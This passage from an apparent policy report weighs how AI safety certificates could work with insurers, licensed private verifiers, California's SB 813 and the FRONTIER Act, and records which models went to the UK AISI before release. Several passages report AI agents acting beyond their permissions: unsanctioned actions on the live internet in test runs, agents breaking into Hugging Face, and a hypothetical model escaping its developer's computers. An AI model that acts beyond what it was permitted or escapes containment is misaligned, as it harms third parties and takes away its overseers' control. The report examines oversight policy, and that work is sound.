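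The underwriter would therefore have to base the £375,000 discount on a judgement of the tests. Claim sizes are also hard to judge. CSIS notes that false statements by a chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI summaries.

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three outright, because the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too uncertain, and customers know much more than insurers about how they use AI. A certificate helps only with the third problem, and only partly, because the insurer would know more about Tarn 2 but would still need to ask what the hospital does with it.

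### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works by pooling risks whose losses mostly occur at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing £1 million. If the losses are independent, it can expect to pay about £20 million a year, and its payouts will exceed £35 million less than once in a thousand years. If it charges 1.5 times its expected losses, it collects £30 million, which is enough in nearly every year.

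Now suppose every hospital uses Tarn 2, and the only danger is a fault that hits all of them at once. The average loss is still £20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 98% of years and £1 billion in the other 2%, when it is £970 million short. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

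Certification could make this worse. If insurers offer hospitals a discount for using a certified model, more hospitals will choose Tarn 2, and one fault that the evaluator missed will affect more of them. An insurer would have to limit how much cover it sells to users of any one model, however good its certificate is.

### Disasters larger than the policy

Calder's insurer pays at most £50 million, even if the harm comes to £50 billion. If better safeguards halve the yearly chance of a £50 billion disaster, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the expected harm to the public falls by £25 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment falls by only £25,000. Even with the loading included, the insurer could justify a discount of at most £37,500.

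So premiums give Calder very little reason to prevent the disasters that matter most to a state evaluator. Its other incentives are also weak, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover.

Governments have stepped in where private insurers couldn't carry the largest losses. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002, and Britain for terrorism in 1993. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government itself cover developers and charge fees based on risk, which it would estimate by surveying experts. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Test results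 could affect the price in all three schemes, so a certificate about biological weapons might be worth more under them than in ordinary insurance.

### Security tests and everyday claims

Most AI-related claims that insurers now see concern copyright, defamation, fraud, discrimination or bad advice, not the weapons and hacking that state evaluators mostly test for. Tarn 2 could have excellent safeguards against helping people make viruses and still give a hospital a made-up drug dose, and the hospital's insurer would pay for the resulting harm.

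The risks that safety tests measure and the risks that insurers cover overlap most in hacking. According to CSIS, AISI reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. An underwriter could use that figure, because a company whose systems an agent broke into might well claim on its cyber policy. However, tests with some safeguards removed would overstate the risk from the product on sale.

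State evaluators can also see models that underwriters can't. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases and benchmarks that are now too easy left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The evaluator's full results might be more useful to an insurer than its certificate, because an underwriter can price either 19 or 31 hours of resistance without a pass mark.

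### Whether insurers would improve the tests

Supporters of insurance reply that insurers don't have to accept the tests they are given. They can collect data on losses, find out which tests predict those losses and pay for better tests. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites America's first mutual fire insurer, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 and which encouraged people to build in brick. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites an institute, funded by American car insurers, that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay the claims.

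Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In a study CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. An insurer that demanded a strict test could lose the customer to one that didn't. CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had good ways to check their customers' security and didn't pool incident data. It wants NIST to run an AI incident database modelled on one for aviation safety. That would help because it could record near misses, which are much more common than large claims.

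Trout thinks the strongest arrangement would be a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers against catastrophes, but that one is unlikely to form unless the law requires cover. With no rival to undercut it, such an insurer could insist on strict tests. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that developers jointly own the insurer, review one another's incidents and pool safety research. All three work for AIUC, which would benefit if more developers bought insurance. Their plan depends on competing developers agreeing to disclose their failures to one another.

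The reply is more convincing for frequent losses than for rare ones. Insurers could learn from claims within a few years whether agents that pass a test leak fewer files, and change the test if they don't, but biological attacks are too rare for insurers to learn from claims which safeguards prevent them. A state evaluator that wants insurers to use its certificates should therefore start with agents that leak data or break into other companies' systems, and let underwriters compare the test results with later claims.

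## Whether the state or licensed private bodies should certify

So far, a state evaluator has tested Tarn 2 and issued its certificate. Several recent American bills would instead leave outside checks on AI to private firms.

Government and private bodies can divide the work in three ways. Under state certification, the government's own staff test the model and issue the certificate. Under licensed verification, the government sets the standard and approves private testers, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Calder hires one of them. Under private certification, a private body writes the standard and runs the tests, as AIUC does for AI agents and TRUSTe did for websites.

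| | State certification | Licensed verification | Private certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret security knowledge | Already has it | Only if the government shares it | Little or none |
| Independence | Exposed to ministers | Exposed to customers, within the licence's rules | Exposed to customers |
| Speed | Slow to hire, so queues are likely | Slow to set up, faster afterwards | Fastest |
| Capacity | About 15 models a year in the earlier example | Grows with demand, if testers exist | Grows with demand, if testers exist |
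| Accountability | Answers to the legislature, but victims may struggle to sue | Can lose its licence | Answers only to customers and the courts |
| Shopping for an easy verifier | None, with a single certifier | A danger if developers choose | The greatest danger |

The state's strongest advantage is its access to secret knowledge. To judge whether Tarn 2's advice on growing a virus is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps attackers usually fail at, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. AISI employs people from the intelligence agencies, and CAISI's agreements allow classified testing. A government could share its questions with IVO staff who hold security clearances, but each additional firm that held them would increase the risk of a leak. If five firms each had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%.

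It is less clear whether the state or private bodies would be more independent. Ministers may press a state certifier to pass a national champion, while private bodies are paid by the developers they certify, who always want to pass. If there were several private bodies, a minister would have to pressure all of them, which would be difficult to keep secret. But a developer wouldn't need to pressure any of them if it could hire a different one.

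Licensing private bodies doesn't increase the number of people able to test AI models. Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which four trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". New IVOs would probably recruit from bodies like AISI and METR, so they would add less testing capacity than the number of licences suggested.

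### Dean Ball's proposal

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes a scheme in which the reward for joining is protection from lawsuits. Ball, a policy researcher, was a fellow at Fathom at the time. Applied to Calder, the scheme would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private verifiers. Applicants must show technical skill and independence from the AI industry.
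2. Each verifier publishes its own safety and security standards. Calder chooses a verifier, or stays out of the scheme altogether.
3. If Calder meets the standards, the verifier certifies it and audits it once a year.
4. While Calder is certified, nobody can sue it in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm that others cause by misusing its models.
5. The protection does not apply if Calder has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
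6. The verifier can take the protection away if Calder breaks the standards.
7. The commission audits the verifiers and renews their licences periodically. It can revoke the licence of a negligent verifier, for example one that ignored a client's breaches, and every company that verifier had certified then loses its protection.

Ball's scheme lies between licensed verification and private certification because the verifiers write their own standards. The commission judges whether a verifier is competent and leaves the choice of methods to competition among verifiers. Ball expects verifiers to specialise, so start-ups selling AI agents might use a different verifier from developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

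Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. A certificate would then not expire whenever Calder made a repair. But a hospital would learn only that Calder was a careful company, not how long Tarn 2's safeguards had held.

The protection would prevent victims from suing Calder if a customer used Tarn 2 to defraud them, but not if Tarn 2 escaped from Calder's own computers during a test and defrauded them. Calder would also remain liable under civil rights and consumer protection laws.

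Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Ball argues that without similar protection for AI developers, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, one case at a time, and lawyers would pursue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. Ball also notes that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, with much of the rest going to lawyers. These complaints about the courts are reasonable, but the telephone comparison is weaker. Ball acknowledges that many industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, but a developer could leave Ball's scheme whenever it liked.

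### Would legal protection bring developers in?

Protection from lawsuits would save Calder money even if no customer had heard of the scheme, whereas a logo is worth only what customers will pay for it. In the earlier example, a certificate earned Calder £20 million, and applying was worthwhile only if Calder had at least a 64% chance of passing. If certification also saved Calder £15 million in expected damages, that threshold would fall to 49%. Waiving the whole fee lowered the 64% threshold by only about one percentage point.

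The saving would be largest for developers whose models do the most harm. One that expected to pay £40 million in damages would apply even if its chance of passing were only 36%. If the test is strict, drawing in these developers is a great advantage, because they are the ones a government most wants to examine and a mark without legal protection does little to attract them. If the test is lax, the scheme brings in the same developers and stops their victims from suing, whereas TRUSTe's seal misled visitors but left them free to sue.

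There is some evidence that developers would want more than this. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a 2025 bill that offered certified developers near-total immunity from injury claims. They complained that the certifying bodies would leave out industry, and the Chamber added that key terms were vague. Both groups represent many companies that don't build frontier models, so their opposition doesn't show that OpenAI or Google would have declined certification.

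The main objection to legal protection is that certifiers would grant it on weak evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company running a fleet of self-driving cars with a certified AI system. The company notices serious faults but keeps the cars on the road, and one car kills a pedestrian. Under the bill as first written, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to look for faults, since they would lose their immunity only for intentional misconduct.

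Ball's version is narrower. It protects Calder from liability only for misuse by others, and Calder would lose that protection for recklessness or gross negligence as well as for deliberate harm. But Calder would still escape liability for ordinary carelessness, and Tarn 2's certificate can't justify that. The 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, and the testers did not examine hacking.

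Full protection would also remove insurers' reason to compare Calder's test results with later losses, because Calder wouldn't need insurance against misuse claims if victims couldn't sue it.

Ball suggests two weaker forms of protection. A legislature could limit full immunity to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of damage. Or it could offer a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume Calder had taken reasonable care unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. Ball accepts that some developers would then stay out. If a presumption saved Calder £5 million instead of £15 million, Calder's threshold for applying would be 58%.

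Current tests seem to support a presumption at most. It should cover only the model version and the danger that the testers examined, and it should not apply to disasters, because tests reveal least about rare and extreme failures.

### How California's bill lost its shield

California considered an idea like Ball's and gradually abandoned most of it. In early 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a model was certified when it injured someone, the company being sued would have had a complete defence unless it had acted intentionally. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

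According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards, each certifier would audit its own independence, and the attorney general could not change a certifier's plan. McNerney agreed to replace the bill's liability shield with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, for developers only. The amended bill also called for rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing who funded each certifier, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

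The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) shows that by January 2026 the bill's main provisions no longer included the presumption either. A new state commission would approve the private bodies, now called IVOs, which would still certify models. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it contained the shield, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives".

The June version of the bill directed the commission to write standards at two levels, one for complying with state law and a higher one for exceptional safety. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two levels.

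Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The signed text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO), the criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider, among other things, an IVO's conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any relevant changes in its funding.

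California will accredit IVOs as competent testers, but the law does not require them to certify anything, and no developer has to hire one. The state must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Calder was probably in a similar position already. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could take a company's compliance with good safety standards into account without a new law.

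This makes California a useful test. If developers hire IVOs after 2028 without a liability shield or a requirement to do so, they must value the mark of quality itself.

### Virginia, Connecticut and Congress

Virginia also narrowed its bill, which would originally have had a state technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The version that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026, after it passed 84–14 and 40–0, only orders a study, Fathom (2026) reported. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs a legislative commission on technology to examine whether anyone can measure AI risks well enough for such a scheme, and what it would cost the state. If the commission favours a scheme, it must also consider whether licensing would work. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification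 Organizations* (2026) sets aside $25,000 for the work, less than a tenth of the illustrative fee for testing Tarn 2 once.

In a letter to the California Assembly, TechNet mentions a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and an IVO proposal in Ohio, and complains that developers could face several incompatible sets of best practices. A pilot could provide evidence that Virginia's study can't, such as how many developers apply and how often two verifiers disagree about the same model.

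On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a stricter proposal for comment, a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). CAISSI's director would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISSI would then be licensing its own competitors if it also sold certificates.

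In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of licensing. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire an IVO, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary lists no protection from lawsuits. The bill doesn't need that incentive, because these developers would have to take part.

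Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an IVO would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting only when the government had licensed one with room for a client, apparently because a shortage of IVOs was expected.

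King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for not writing technical standards into law. That flexibility is valuable when models change every few months, but it also leaves a standard much vaguer than "withstood specialists for at least 20 hours". Two honest IVOs could study the same company and reach opposite conclusions, because there is no agreed way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster.

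In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for the committee to take it up that month and to add rules on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

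The two proposals also face a dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called such an override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new verification duties on developers, and its summary names Illinois's law, which requires yearly audits, as a target. California's SB 813 might survive because it places no duties on developers.

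### Developers that shop for an easy verifier

Fathom wants a competitive market of verifiers, all working to one public standard. Competition should encourage better methods, but it also lets developers look for the easiest test. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test certified 720 safe models and 40 of the 200 unsafe ones. Suppose a second verifier opens with a test that catches only 40% of unsafe models, and the developers of all 200 switch to it. It would certify 120 of them, and the unsafe share of certified models would rise from 5.3% to 14.3%. A buyer who saw only the mark couldn't tell which verifier had issued it.

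Ball's answer is to strip every client of its protection from lawsuits when its verifier loses its licence. Calder would then have a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. But suppose a lenient verifier saves Calder £10 million in delays and repairs, and Calder sees a 5% chance of losing protection worth £100 million. The expected loss is only £5 million, so Calder would still choose the lenient verifier. The threat also becomes less believable as a verifier grows, because if most leading developers used the same one, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and a commission might be afraid to do it.

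The FRONTIER Act has a better rule. An IVO would lose its licence if the models it verified fell short of the standard, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An IVO would therefore protect itself by reporting problems. The rule works only if someone later discovers that the models fell short, which may take years for rare dangers.

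Payment rules only partly protect a private certifier's independence. SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) charge the developer a market rate, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but a developer that fails can still hire a different IVO the next year.

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, has proposed a clearinghouse so that developers would not pay their evaluators directly. Under such an arrangement, Calder could pay a fixed fee to the clearinghouse, which would choose and pay the IVO. Calder could not shop around, and the IVO would lose no income if it failed Tarn 2. The pooled or government funding that Anthropic prefers would have a similar effect.

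The clearinghouse would need enough expertise to avoid sending a model with biological risks to a firm that specialises in privacy. It would also need protection from its funders, since three or four developers might supply most of the money. With only a handful of qualified IVOs, it might have little to choose from. Even so, a clearinghouse deals with the cause of shopping, while Ball's rule only punishes some of the results.

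### Which tests to keep and which to delegate

The state should keep any test that depends on secrets. That includes most tests of whether a model can help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, hacking tests that use undisclosed software flaws, and searches for backdoors in foreign models that rely on intelligence reports. Ball's scheme also allows for this, since it includes giving models to the government for national security testing among the safeguards developers should adopt. Tarn 2's biological certificate should therefore come from AISI or CAISSI.

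Private firms could do most of the remaining checks. They could test whether Calder follows its own rules, whether AI agents built on Tarn 2 leak files or exceed their instructions, and how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks that are already public. These checks require skill but no access to secret information, and they are the ones customers and insurers care about most. Delegating them would also free the state's testers to assess weapons risks and to examine models whose developers haven't applied for certification.

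The state would still need to set the standard for the delegated tests and decide who may run them. Having government reviewers read every report, as in the encryption scheme, would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient IVO but could create another long queue. It would be quicker to let IVOs issue certificates and have the state retest some of the models they pass. Suppose an IVO certifies 20 models in a year and five of them are unsafe. If the state retests four of the 20 at random, and its test catches 80% of unsafe models, it has about a 62% chance of catching at least one. That would cost far less than testing all 20, and no IVO could know in advance which models the state would choose.

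## Who has submitted models for government testing and who has declined

Under a voluntary scheme, an evaluator can test Tarn 2 only if Calder submits it. Governments have been asking developers for unreleased models since 2023, and the responses give some evidence of how developers might treat a certification service. The evidence is imperfect because these companies had no certificate to gain and less reason to fear a public failure.

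The leading American companies have mostly agreed to government testing, though some were slow to provide access. At the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak announced that the main developers would let governments test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given Britain's AISI such access, while Google DeepMind had given some. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access later that year. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a pledge to be open about its testing, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the safety details. The company said it had kept its commitments. It later gave AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, before release.

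### The model that AISI did not get

About a week after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to AISI before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. Mythos 5.1 is available only to a limited group of approved customers. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the same time for general use, but it lets vetted specialists do hacking and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which came in the same week as that of Mythos 5.1.

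Accounts differ on how unusual it was for Anthropic not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this was a first for any major model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls it only a first for Anthropic. Neither claim fits well with the disputes of early 2024, but it was at least the first time Anthropic had left AISI out since they began working together.

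Nobody disputes that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to give others access. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report. In a statement quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it stressed that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested Astra. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access.

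Anthropic did not explain why it kept its latest Claude model from pre-release testing by the UK's AISI. British officials suspected that it was falling into line with the Trump administration, and feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that AISI was able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations too, after a US government review. This casts doubt on the simplest explanation, that the latest model was for Americans only.

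AISI lost both an early look at the model and a chance to influence its safeguards before release. In April, AISI's testers had found that the first Mythos model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which it did in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Anthropic had also said in 2025 that government testers' findings led it to change its safeguards, which is easiest before a model is on sale. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, which would mean the American review was not a full substitute.

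### The request from Washington

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

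That explains Anthropic's behaviour better than OpenAI's. If the policy covered every new frontier model, AISI should not have had access to Astra three weeks earlier. The White House may have made its request after AISI tested Astra, or applied the policy less evenly than the official suggested.

In June, before Anthropic submitted Mythos 5.1, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it was concerned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic then needed American approval to restore some access to Mythos 5, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported. The administration also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic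 had just lost its foreign users to a government order and had good reason to treat the government's next request as an instruction, so it is hard to know whether it would have submitted Mythos 5.1 if the choice had been entirely its own.

The request reportedly affected more than one model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to test them. AISI could presumably still use the public versions like any other customer, but it had missed the chance to find problems before release.

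The White House reversed its position in October. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that AISI would keep its early access. The newspaper said Narayan had lobbied for the change. The reversal came 17 days after Politico revealed the request, but almost six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

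The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. AISI reportedly did not get that next model, Opus 5.5, so by that measure Mythos 5.1 was not an exception. AISI did receive the next Mythos model early, since its December findings on monitoring, described earlier, include a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But Washington dropped its request only after British ministers negotiated, and a less friendly government might not have succeeded. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks to get Mythos 5, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1 when it began testing in September. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The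 October reversal counts against that prediction, although Narayan's caution suggests that McBride may have a point.

| Model | Release | AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not |
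| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | By early December 2026 | Yes, according to AISI's December findings |

### Why nobody can complete the table

The British government will not say which other models belong in the table. In January 2026, it was asked in a written parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as had happened with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", because of commercial and security sensitivities. AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

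If AISI has published nothing about a model, the developer may have refused to submit it, or AISI may never have asked for it, may still be testing it, or may have kept the results private. Suppose AISI asks ten developers for a model, eight agree, and AISI publishes results for four of the eight. Six developers then have no published results, but only two of them refused. A hospital that distrusted all six for refusing would be wrong about four of them.

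This removes the pressure to take part that unravelling depends on, because customers can't hold a refusal against Calder if they can't tell it from a private test.

The government has some good reasons not to disclose which models it has tested. Announcing a test could reveal that a new model is coming, and AISI relies on the goodwill of developers that might object to publicity. The first reason is much weaker once the model is on sale, and the government has already made exceptions. In September, while facing criticism over Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office readily named Astra as a model that AISI had tested.

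The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 systems that the institute has studied, but that total doesn't show which developers refused or how many of the systems the institute received before release. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 because people familiar with the matter spoke to the Financial Times. A refusal by a less famous developer might never be reported, so the known cases probably understate how often developers decline.

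### The American framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a more formal arrangement in the United States. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes how it should work:

1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) designs classified tests of models' hacking abilities and sets a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
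2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Developers may face more pressure in practice than the text suggests. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

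The sequence set by the order also helps explain why AISI had to wait. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the American government gets its preview before any trusted partner. A foreign evaluator could at best be a trusted partner, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that in August it was still unclear whether foreign governments would qualify.

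The White House presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August. The companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from unnamed sources, who told Axios' *Scoop* that a covered model must be closed, meaning that the public can't download it, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Developers with no covered models haven't declined to take part, because the government hasn't asked them to.

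The administration does not plan to publish the framework. In September, organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

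### A secret result is no use as a public mark

Suppose Calder submits Tarn 2 for the 30-day review and releases it a month later. Calder can't tell a hospital what standard the model met, because the NSA's threshold is classified. There may not have been a standard, since the threshold determines whether a model is powerful enough to be covered, not whether it is safe enough to release. If anything, the label "covered frontier model" should make the hospital more cautious, because it means the NSA thinks Tarn 2 is good at hacking.

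Calder might still advertise that the American government had reviewed Tarn 2. The hospital would have no public register to check the claim against, and it couldn't learn whether the reviewers had found problems or whether Calder had fixed them. It also couldn't compare Tarn 2 with a model from a company that the White House never invited. By the earlier formula for deciding whether to apply, an honest company could expect very little profit from such a review.

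An unclear mark can still influence customers. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear losing business to closed models that appear "government-approved". This would resemble what happened with TRUSTe's seal, which website visitors took as a sign of good conduct even though it did not measure conduct. Smaller developers would have a harder time challenging such a mark than TRUSTe's critics did, because Edelman could at least look up which sites had the seal.

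The NSA has good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret, but an evaluator can publish the standard, the version tested and the result without revealing its questions, as in the imaginary certificate for Tarn 2. Under the American framework, none of this information is public.

### What companies did with an earlier promise

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to reconstruct companies' behaviour from what they publish. It covers 16 companies that signed up to eight voluntary commitments, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments, and protecting model weights from theft.

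Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 smaller promises, each quoted from the original text. For each promise, a company scored one if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it had kept it, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and promise. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at two-thirds each. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is compatible with its other figures, because the average would have been under 21% even if the remaining two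 companies had also scored two-thirds.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5% of the companies) got the point for sharing information with governments, the measure most relevant to certification. Both got it for their agreements with the American institute. The result probably understates how much companies shared, because the researchers counted only what companies had published. A company that let a government test its models without disclosing it would have scored zero. Google got no point, although Politico had reported that Google DeepMind gave the British institute some early access. A company could also get the point by signing an agreement that permitted testing, which is weaker evidence than a completed test.

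The scores are some evidence against adverse selection. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, and the two companies with testing agreements scored highest. So the first companies to accept government testing seem to have been the more careful ones, unlike the websites that later bought TRUSTe's seal. But large AI developers may have scored higher partly because they publish more. Some promises also made little sense for the other companies, several of which don't mainly build models.

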